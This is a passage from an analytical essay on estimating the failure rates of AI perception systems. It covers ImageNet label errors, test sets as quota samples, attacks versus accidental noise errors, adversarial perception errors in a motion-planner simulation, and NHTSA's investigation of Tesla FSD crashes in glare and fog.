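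Checking the 10,000 or so apparent mistakes by hand is an affordable remedy, but the checkers have to be very accurate. If they misjudge one case in a hundred, they make about 100 mistakes, as many as the worse component made. People also often disagree about the disputed photographs. Guo found that ImageNet's two independent sets of corrected labels disagree for 14% of photographs on whether the original label was right.

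Checking apparent mistakes also misses the cases in which the component and the label are wrong in the same way, because the test counts them as correct. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose labels they could correct. When the corrected labels replaced the original ones, NASNet fell from first place to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet had apparently learned some of the labellers' habitual mistakes.

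Collecting difficult photographs can increase the share of wrong labels, because classifiers consistently "fail" on mislabeled photographs, just as they do on hard scenes. Guo examined 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those that annotators could judge, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. The graduate students who selected ImageNet-A's photographs by hand seem to have prevented this. One annotator, working for Guo without seeing any model's answers, found wrong labels on 10% of the photographs they could judge, about the same as in ImageNet. But the annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 photographs, so the true share could be from 7% to 37%.

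### Test sets as quota samples

Even with perfect labels, test results would still depend on which images the set contains. Goldman and Tsotsos compare image sets to quota samples in opinion polling. A pollster who needs fifty men and fifty women can stop whoever looks willing outside a station. The numbers of men and women will be right, but people who stop may think differently from people who hurry past. Likewise, the makers of an image set decide on the classes and the number of images in each, then take what a search engine or a photographer offers. The usual error bar is calculated as if chance alone decided which images got in, but a scene that nobody photographed and put online had no chance of being included.

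They express the consequence in a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images that the component could ever meet and n the number in the test. Let σ² be the variance of its results over all N images, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is at most 1/4. Let ρ be the correlation between an image's being in the test and the component's getting it right. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

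E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

In a random sample, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks as n grows. In a quota sample, ρ is unknown, and the sample contains no information about it. In the worst case, n cancels out of the formula and the expected squared error is about σ², however many images the sample contains.

The worst case is sound, but the example that follows it is unrealistic. Goldman and Tsotsos set ρ at 0.1, which social scientists would call small, and conclude that a test must include half of all possible images to come within five points of the true accuracy. By their own limit, ρ² cannot exceed n/(N − n), so a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test includes at least about 1% of all possible images. No real test set comes close to that. They also conclude that measured accuracies are probably far from the truth, but the lack of a useful bound on the error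 does not show that the error is large.

Adding more images of the same kind doesn't remove a bias in how people chose them. Scores on the three re-collected ImageNet sets differ by up to 14 points, even though each has an error bar of about one point. The error bar applies to the process that produced the photographs, so it can't be carried over to a camera in the field, where a different process produces the images.

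### Recorded images, old scores and missing labels

Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays change little from one year to the next, the collection can serve as a random sample of the X-rays a diagnostic program will process there. Applying the result to other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

Many perception components work in one place with one camera, which makes it practical to test them on a random sample of the images they record. The owner of a factory gate could record everything for a year, draw images at random and pay somebody to label them. With 30,000 independent images, correct labels and no failures, the zero-failure bound is 1 in 10,000 for that gate. Sampling gets harder as the operating domain grows. A carmaker would have to draw from everything its cars' cameras record, and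 the sample would still leave out next year's roads and the cars' new owners. Labels are also a problem for domains of any size.

A different reason for optimism is the regularity in the results of Recht and colleagues. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed between the old and new photographs, and a straight line fits the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A classifier that scores 80% on the old test set should therefore score about 69% on the new one. If accuracy in the field followed test accuracy as closely, a developer could correct for the shift.

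Drawing the line requires labelled results from the new set. Recht and colleagues fitted it to classifiers they had tested on both sets, and their other two sets have different lines. A camera in the field would have its own line, with an unknown slope and offset. The line also can't be used to estimate rare failure rates. It covers old scores from 21% to 83%, and extending it to a perfect old score gives a predicted error rate of 9% on the new set. A curved version fits better and avoids this problem, but it still has two unknown numbers to estimate, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is far outside the data. The pattern is good evidence that the better classifier on a test set will also be better on similar photographs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for either classifier.

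The remaining option is to estimate accuracy in the field without labelling any field images. One approach uses something that can be observed without a label, such as the classifier's confidence. Suppose that on a labelled test set it is right in 99% of the cases where it is confident and in 70% of the others. If it is confident about 60% of the images from the field, its estimated accuracy there is

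0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%

Another approach sorts images by visible conditions, such as night or rain, and reweights the test results to match how often each condition occurs in the field. In the weighted sum, the shares w come from unlabelled recordings, while the probabilities p still come from the test set.

Both approaches assume, as Goldman and Tsotsos state for surveys in general, that among cases with the same observed features, the outcome has the same distribution in the sample as in the population. Here, this means that confident answers must be right as often in the field as in the test. If fog makes the classifier wrong in 10% of its confident answers without making it less confident, its accuracy falls to 82%, but the estimate stays at 87.4%. Detecting the difference would require labelled images from the field.

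The assumption can fail badly. Alongside ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 pictures meant to show only things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 assigned each picture to one of those classes with high confidence. Most of these answers are wrong, but some may be right, because a later inspection that Guo cites found an object from one of those classes in 20% of the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues selected these pictures too, so the collection shows that confidence can mislead, but not how often.

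Guo provides a less contrived test, which uses labels instead of a classifier's answers. Two AI models checked photographs for wrong labels, and Guo used their error rates on four sets of ImageNet photographs to correct their results on ImageNet-A. The corrected estimate was that 0% to 3% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, while the human annotator put the share at 10%. The two models had jointly caught only one of the errors the annotator found, compared with 40% to 72% of the errors in the ImageNet sets.

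## Noise experiments: whether attacks reveal the rate of accidents

Labelled images from the field are expensive, whereas an attack needs only the component, some images and some computing time. If attack results also showed how often a component fails by accident, testers could avoid most of that expense. The best evidence for a connection between attack results and accidental failures comes from experiments with random noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

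In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that the more often noise makes a classifier err, the smaller the change an attacker needs to fool it. They also found that a simple formula roughly predicts the size of that change.

### The distance to the nearest error

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, three per pixel. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Noise with standard deviation s adds an independent random amount to each number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The squares of these amounts average s², so the noise typically moves an image by s × √150,528, which is about 39 when s = 0.1.

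Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and that the original image lies at distance d from it. The shortest route to an error is straight towards the boundary. Noise causes an error only if it moves the image by more than d in that direction, and its movement in any single direction follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. If m is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

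m = 1 − Φ(d/s)

d = s × Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

For s = 0.1, this gives the following distances:

| Error rate in noise (m) | Φ⁻¹(1 − m) | Distance to the nearest error (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00 | 0.60 |

Noise moves the image much further than an attacker has to, but almost all of that movement is in directions that don't affect the model's answer. Changes of 0.60 and 0.23 would both be invisible if spread evenly over the image, because they would alter each pixel value by only about 0.4 and 0.15 of a step, respectively, on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

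The error rates in the table differ by a factor of 10 million, but the distances differ by a factor of less than three. An attacker allowed to move the image by up to 1 would succeed in every row, and would still succeed if noise caused only one error in 10²³ copies. Knowing that an attack succeeded therefore does very little to narrow down the error rate in noise.

### How well the formula fits

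A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on five classifiers. Three sort the 32 by 32 pixel images in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and two sort ImageNet photographs. For each dataset, one classifier had ordinary training and another was trained on images with added noise, at standard deviations of up to 0.4. The third CIFAR-10 classifier had adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

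For each test image, the researchers found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1, with a standard attack that changes the image in small steps to make the classifier's answer worse. If the boundary between correct and incorrect answers were flat, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most lay close to this prediction. The adversarially trained classifier deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

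The formula fits individual images less well. Ford and colleagues illustrate one from each collection. For the CIFAR-10 image, at a noise level of 0.04, the formula predicted an error at 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. For the ImageNet photograph of a panda, at a noise level of 0.08, the formula predicted an error at 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189.

These predictions of distance are reasonably good. But estimating accident rates means using the formula in reverse, from distance to error rate, where small discrepancies become large ones. The distance found for the CIFAR-10 image implies one error in about 28,000 noisy copies. In the experiment, the classifier labeled about one copy in 480 as a frog, so the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 60. The gap may be larger, because the predicted distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of about 2%. Either that rate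 includes other wrong answers, or a decimal point is misplaced. For the panda, the distance implies one error in 110, but the classifier labeled only one noisy copy in 1,000 as a miniature poodle. A search for any wrong answer then found one at a distance of 0.024, for which the formula would give an error rate of 38%.

There is also little reason to estimate the error rate in noise this way, because a computer can add noise to an image thousands of times and count the errors. Counting becomes impractical only when the rate is very low. For example, showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without an error. But the formula is most sensitive to the distance of the error at these low rates. At s = 0.1, an error at a distance of 0.50 implies a rate of one in 3.5 million, and an error at 0.45 implies one in about 290,000.

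### Attacks as an upper bound

An attack result could still be useful as an upper limit on the accident rate. Suppose that an attacker can change an image in any way that dust, lens flare, low light or rain could, and always finds a harmful change if one exists. The attacker could then cause a failure in every scene that the component gets wrong by accident, so the share of scenes open to attack must be at least as high as the share that fail by accident. A few hundred images are enough to estimate the share open to attack. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large comparison of vision models, similarly uses attacks as a stand-in for the worst case.

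The logic is valid, but the assumptions are hard to meet. Researchers usually limit an attack to small changes, measured by a distance like the one above, and fog changes an image far more. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that even shifting an image by one pixel, which people would hardly notice, is usually a large change by this measure. A component that withstands every small change could therefore still fail in fog or when its camera moves slightly.

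An attacker may also overlook an error that exists. Gilmer and colleagues cite three studies that together found 18 published defences to be weaker than their developers had reported. The attacks used in the original tests had got stuck and missed errors. Similarly, the altered road signs failed to fool production cars in 84 of 90 runs, but this does not prove that the cars' vision rarely fails by accident.

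When attacks succeed, the upper limit they set on the accident rate is often too high to be useful. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested 76 models for segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road or person. A common attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely. The resulting limit on the accident rate is 100%, which gives no information. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the computing time they took doesn't give a usable rate per hour either, because a faster computer would produce a higher rate for the same component.

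For random noise, there is a much tighter limit. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about the normal distribution, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. Take many noisy copies of an image and let ε be the median distance from a copy to its nearest error, with ε greater than 0. Rearranged, the theorem says that

m ≤ 1 − Φ(ε/s)

Among boundaries with the same error rate, a flat one keeps errors farthest from the typical noisy copy. A proof that more than half of all noisy copies have no error within 0.60 would therefore show that the error rate at s = 0.1 is at most one in a billion. Checking a few hundred copies in this way could replace three billion trials.

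This seems to me the strongest argument that resistance to attack can limit a failure rate, but it requires a proof that no closer error exists, not just an attack that failed to find one. Ford and colleagues note that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The result would also apply only to this kind of noise on this image.

### Attacks as a poor guide to ordinary risk

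Gilmer and colleagues, whose group includes a lead researcher on the noise experiments, argue that research on small changes has little to do with the risks of most real systems. Their main example is a stop sign, which an attacker could knock over instead of spending days designing a subtle pattern for it. Wind also knocks signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car has to cope with all of these, and resistance to subtle patterns doesn't help it do so.

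They also propose the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the component gets one wrong. It works on every component with an error rate above zero. Many defences against small changes to images make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so they make this attack easier and accidents more frequent.

One of their own tests supports the argument. They tested the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks that used small changes, by drawing a line across each digit at a random position and angle. The digits were still easy to read, but the median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six. An attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier to do this, and a scratch on a lens could have a similar effect.

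Attacks can also succeed against classifiers with extremely low error rates in practice, as well as in the formula. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the classifier misclassified fewer than one in 100 million test cases.

In a separate section of the paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagrees with part of this account. His colleagues suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the space of possible images should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the size of that part usually doesn't matter, because reliability in ordinary use depends on how often errors come up, and security depends on whether an attacker can find and repeat them. One well-known attack calculates a single change for each image, and for most undefended classifiers that change very probably causes an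 error. Random noise has zero probability of producing exactly the same change. An attack can therefore succeed almost every time even though the errors it uses add nothing to the accident rate.

Goodfellow's position again raises the question of how often attacks occur. He reproduces a comparison in which a defended classifier did worse than an undefended one on ordinary images and better on attacked ones. The defended classifier made fewer errors overall only if at least 7.1% of the images were attacked. Presumably far fewer of the signs a car encounters have been altered, so its owner would be better off with the undefended classifier, at least in terms of the number of errors.

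### Whether attacks and accidents share causes

Even if attacks can't measure the accident rate, Ford and colleagues believe that accidental failures and failures under attack have a common cause, which would mean that reducing one also reduces the other. When they plotted slices through the space of images, the error found by an attack and the error found by noise lay in the same connected region, and the attack had found the part closest to the original image. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also made the classifier more resistant to noise, and training on noise made it moderately more resistant to attacks.

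Testing a defence in noise can help show whether it works against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later turned out not to work, and none of them had reduced errors in noise. A noise test is much easier to run than a thorough attack and might have exposed these failures earlier. The test isn't always reliable, though, since the defended digit classifier resisted small changes without improving in noise.

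The connection is weaker for other conditions. Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on a benchmark of 15 artificial corruptions, including blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training and training on noise both improved the average score on CIFAR-10, but both made the classifier worse in severe fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary classifier was right 85.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

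The ImageNet results show why the average can mislead: the same training could reduce accidents in one place and increase them in another. Training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on noisy photographs but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on foggy ones. If a camera's difficult images were half noisy and half foggy, its accuracy on them would rise from about 50% to 61%. In a harbour where nine in ten were foggy and the rest noisy, it would fall from about 58% to 55%.

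Ford and colleagues also found an accidental failure. Their noise-trained ImageNet classifier was right on 57% of photographs with the heaviest noise when they added the noise directly, but on only 10% in the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions.

More recent comparisons cover many more models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested 61 object detectors against attacks and artificial corruptions, and scored each by its worst result. Performance under corruption correlated strongly with accuracy on ordinary images, but not with resistance to attacks. This is weak evidence that attack resistance and performance under corruption are unrelated, because nearly all the detectors failed under a few corruptions, such as fog and some kinds of motion blur, so their corruption scores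 varied little. For segmentation models, the paper's summary calls the correlation strong, but its text describes it as positive but not strong, and only for one type of attack.

Improvements against one natural change seem to carry over better to other natural changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100,000 models and found that models that cope better with one distribution shift tend to cope better with others. A developer worried about fog would probably learn more from a test in rain than from an attack.

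Two papers from 2026 also give reasons to treat attacks and accidents separately. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a model less robust to distribution shift. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* points out that a feature that a tiny attack can disrupt may still withstand other changes, such as blur or a different contrast. A network that relies on such features may be easy to attack and still work well in a hospital.

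Some researchers now use measures that fall between the average case and the worst case. *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods by probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random change to an image leaves the classifier's answer the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training a network to withstand most changes instead of all of them. These approaches are closer to measuring an accident rate than worst-case tests are, because they consider how many changes cause an error, not just whether any do. But the experimenter still chooses the mix of changes, which may differ from the mix the system encounters in use.

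### Errors that make a car crash

A perception error matters most when it changes what the car does. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for small errors that would make a simulated car crash. They left the images unaltered and changed the list of surrounding vehicles that the perception component passes to the motion planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed. They could shift a vehicle's position, turn it slightly or remove it briefly.

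They tested two planners in five scenarios, including overtaking a parked vehicle and turning across oncoming traffic. To make the errors realistic, they trained a statistical model on the mistakes of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with lidar (laser distance sensing). They then adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario caused no collisions.

To search for harmful errors, the researchers first hid one vehicle at a time from the car for a whole run to find which ones it would hit. For each of those, they narrowed the gap in detection to the shortest one that still caused a collision. A random search then restored some of the missing detections and added small errors of position and angle, keeping a change only if the car still crashed and the perception score improved.

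In one left turn, the car crashed after missing one detection out of 384. Position errors averaged 12 centimetres and angle errors about 3 degrees. Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99% of BEVFusion's ordinary results. Their likelihood under the error model fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of ordinary sequences.

A high likelihood here applies to one exact sequence of errors, so it doesn't mean that such crashes are common. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it comes up about once in 10²² attempts. Each mixed sequence is less likely, but there are vastly more of them. Finding out how often the car would crash requires adding up the probabilities of all the harmful sequences, which Sadeghi and colleagues say can't be done in practice.

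Their other results don't establish the rate of accidents. By the zero-failure calculation, 100 clean runs put the collision rate in a scenario below about 3%, and even that bound is optimistic because the researchers had adjusted the system to get clean runs. When they added random changes to the harmful sequences, collisions soon became less frequent while the perception scores stayed high. Each harmful sequence therefore seems to occupy a small region, but nobody knows how many such regions there are.

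Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability exceeds a given safety limit. They still recommend the search because it reveals weaknesses that a developer can repair. For example, some of the harmful sequences misled the vehicle-tracking software by shifting the vehicles' reported positions a little at a time. Estimating the total would require a different kind of simulation that makes failures more common and then weights them to match their real frequency. It would also require an error model that is accurate for rare errors as well as typical ones.

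## Tesla's cameras in glare and fog: counting failures from crash reports

A researcher can run a simulated left turn thousands of times and record every error, but on public roads a perception error often becomes known only if it contributes to a crash that somebody investigates. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and airborne dust.

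Tesla sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The investigation is mainly about this software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system.

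### Nine crashes

NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation of four crashes, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles because it includes newer model years. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigation was apparently still at that stage in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it.

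By March the number of crashes had risen from four to nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the perception component failed too, as FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording leaves it unclear whether this applies to all nine.

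The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and even if it had, six would remain. With only nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such crashes the update may affect is 7% to 70%.

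NHTSA can't yet compare crashes before and after the update because it doesn't know when Tesla deployed the update or which vehicles have it. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. It plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. If all six qualify, the total would rise to 15.

### Errors that never reach the count

The monitor's alerts could help count how often the cameras were blinded, but only when the monitor works. It presumably relies on the same cameras as the rest of FSD, so the glare that hides a car may also stop the monitor from detecting a problem. The investigation counts a crash as a poor-visibility crash if the vehicle detected the condition, somebody identified it afterwards, or a consumer alleged it. If the monitor misses the condition, the crash is counted only if somebody identifies the condition later or a consumer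 alleges it.

Consumer complaints have not yet helped to count these failures, as NHTSA lists none behind the visibility investigation. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as driving through red lights, 44 of NHTSA's 58 incidents came from complaints, and only three of those 44 involved a crash. It is easier for drivers to tell that their car has run a red light than that its cameras have missed another car in low sun, especially if they have already braked.

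Drivers who brake in time also keep errors out of the crash count. Roughly,

crashes = encounters in poor visibility × probability of a miss × probability that the driver doesn't intervene in time

Suppose FSD meets 100,000 slower vehicles in glare or fog and misses 1% of them. If drivers correct 99% of the 1,000 misses, 10 crashes remain. If drivers grow less attentive and correct only 98%, there are 20 crashes, although the cameras work as well as before. If Tesla also halves the number of misses to 500, there are 10 crashes again, so the crash count doesn't reflect the improvement.

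Such a change in attention is plausible. Digital Trends describes automation complacency, the tendency to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly. Tesla also changed the warning in 2024, turning the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers.

Estimating the number of misses from crashes requires knowing how often drivers intervene. If drivers fail to correct one miss in ten, the failure rate that Britain's HSE typically assumes for human operators, nine crashes correspond to about 90 dangerous misses. If they fail to correct one in 1,000, the figure is about 9,000.

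The reporting rules also limit what can be counted. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, manufacturers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was active at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that the order doesn't cover near-misses or require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects rather than a basis for comparing companies. It did provide that warning in this case, since four reports were enough to start an investigation.

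Even a reportable crash reaches NHTSA only if the manufacturer finds out about it and recognises that its system was involved. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The senators add that a severe crash can disable the equipment that sends data to Tesla, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The most serious crashes could therefore be the easiest for Tesla's automatic system to miss, although they are also the most likely to attract police and reporters.

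People outside the agency have even less information. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in November 2026, but the redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records. A crash involving FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, is not necessarily a perception failure, and outsiders often can't find out whether glare or fog contributed.

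Some crashes are hard to classify even when they are widely reported. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or established that the flares and flashing lights had affected the cameras. Both would have to be true for the crash to be added to the nine.

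### How much nine crashes can tell

Even a complete count would be uncertain because nine is a small number. If crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number μ over the period, the probability of exactly k crashes is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

With nine crashes observed, the usual 95% range for the underlying average, μ, is 4.1 to 17.1. If μ were 4.1, there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or more crashes, and if it were 17.1, there would be a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer.

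Dividing by the share of crashes that NHTSA found accounts for the missing ones. Nobody knows this share, but if it is between a quarter and all of them, the lower end of the range stays at 4.1 and the upper end becomes 17.1 / 0.25, or about 68. If all six additional incidents qualified, the range would be about 8 to 99.

Turning any of these numbers into a rate requires a measure of exposure. The two March documents give only the number of vehicles, which is a poor measure because many owners may rarely use FSD or not subscribe to it at all. Nine crashes among 2,410,002 vehicles is one per 268,000. The same nine among the 3,203,754 vehicles in the engineering analysis is one per 356,000. The rate appears to fall by a quarter only because the engineering analysis covers more vehicles.

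Miles driven with FSD in glare or fog would be a better measure. Suppose that the cars had driven 5 billion miles with FSD over the period, and that between 0.1% and 1% of those miles were in such conditions. (Both figures are invented.) The exposure would then be 5 million to 50 million miles, and the crash rate would be somewhere between

4.1 / 50 million miles = 1 in 12 million miles

68 / 5 million miles = 1 in 73,000 miles

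The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 170. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although Tesla changed the software during the period. It counts crashes instead of misses, so an estimate of how often the cameras miss a vehicle would also have to include the uncertainty about drivers.

### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA tried to fill many of these gaps with a letter to Tesla on 2 July 2026. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Failing to respond properly can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Several of the requests closely match what one would need to estimate a failure rate.

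| Needed for a rate | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles driven each month since July 2024, by driving mode and vehicle model |
| Count of failures | All poor-visibility crashes with FSD active at any time from 15 seconds before the crash, with location, speed, alerts and video |
| Performance in each condition | The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
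| The monitor's own errors | Correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, for the old and new versions |
| Time for the driver to respond | Delays between the loss of visibility, its recognition, the alert and the system's disengagement |
| A known version of the system | Dates, hardware and software versions for each relevant change, with its expected and actual effect on crashes |

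The mileage request separates miles with FSD from miles with a human driving, but does not separate clear weather from fog. Even a complete answer would therefore leave out the share of driving done in each condition, which is the weight each condition gets in the failure-rate sum. Tesla could probably estimate some of these shares. The sun's position is predictable, so a record of when, where and in which direction a car drove would show how often it faced a low sun. Weather records could show how often it drove in fog, though less accurately because fog is often local. The monitor's log would be a poor substitute, since it leaves out the conditions that the monitor failed to detect.

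The monitor's error counts depend on the mix of images in the test data. NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla's data contain, and the answer would help in interpreting the counts.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla how it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes led to more missed objects. A detector usually reports an object only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false detections but also some real ones. Drivers notice unnecessary braking more easily than missed objects, so a manufacturer that adjusted the threshold mainly in response to complaints could make the system more pleasant to use but more dangerous.

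The letter also asks about conditions that the monitor cannot recognise and about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The answers could explain why the failures happen, even if they don't show how often.

### Fog, low sun and distance

Detection distance matters because a car that sees an obstacle too late may still hit it. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the distance in metres that a car needs for a comfortable stop as

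s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). At 65 mph on a dry road, the formula gives about 87 metres. If fog reduced the detection distance to 60 metres, the car could detect every stationary vehicle in its path and still be unable to stop comfortably for any of them.

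Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how weather affects five publicly available detection models. In a simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The models' average confidence in detecting the stop sign had to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, and stay there. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

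Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. Denser fog consistently reduced the confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five models, whether or not something blocked the sign. In one of the harsher scenarios, with dense fog, a low sun and a stop sign of altered colour and texture, the five models' confidence at the stopping distance averaged 0.02. With a similarly altered sign in clear weather and a high sun, it averaged about 0.40.

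The evidence on glare is much weaker. The lowest sun in the first set of scenarios was 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" often meant darkness. The researchers describe one scenario with severe glare, but it also used an altered sign, and the average confidence at the stopping distance was again about 0.40. The glare seems not to have lowered confidence any further at that distance.

The experiments also can't show how often Tesla's cameras fail. The five models aren't Tesla's, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather. They compared the simulations with drives in a real car, but the two drives they describe tested a sign partly hidden by a person, not fog or glare. Two-thirds of the first 972 scenarios had fog because they gave each level of fog equal weight, so the share of scenarios that the models failed would not be a failure rate for ordinary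 roads.

The pass mark was also too generous for wet roads, because the researchers used the dry stopping distance throughout. In heavy rain, by their formula, the car might need twice as much room. The results still support the concern that fog makes misses more likely. They identify fog as a triggering condition, which is a feature of the scene that can cause an error in a system working as designed.

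### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says that FSD makes driving safer, but also says on its website that the system requires active supervision and doesn't make a car autonomous. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA asks whether some much broader claims are accurate, citing a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the investigation moved to its second stage, according to *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics.

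Tesla also publishes figures on crashes in general. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", or about one-seventh as many. In their letter, which draws largely on a Reuters investigation, Markey and Blumenthal argue that Tesla's methods exaggerate FSD's safety advantage.

One criticism is that Tesla compared crashes of different severity. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag inflated, but for other cars it counted crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, which is a broader category. If an average car had one airbag crash and two tow-away crashes over some distance, a Tesla with the same record would appear twice as safe. The senators note that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag crashes instead.

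Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older. Newer cars from many manufacturers have features that prevent crashes or make them less severe, so part of the difference may not be due to FSD.

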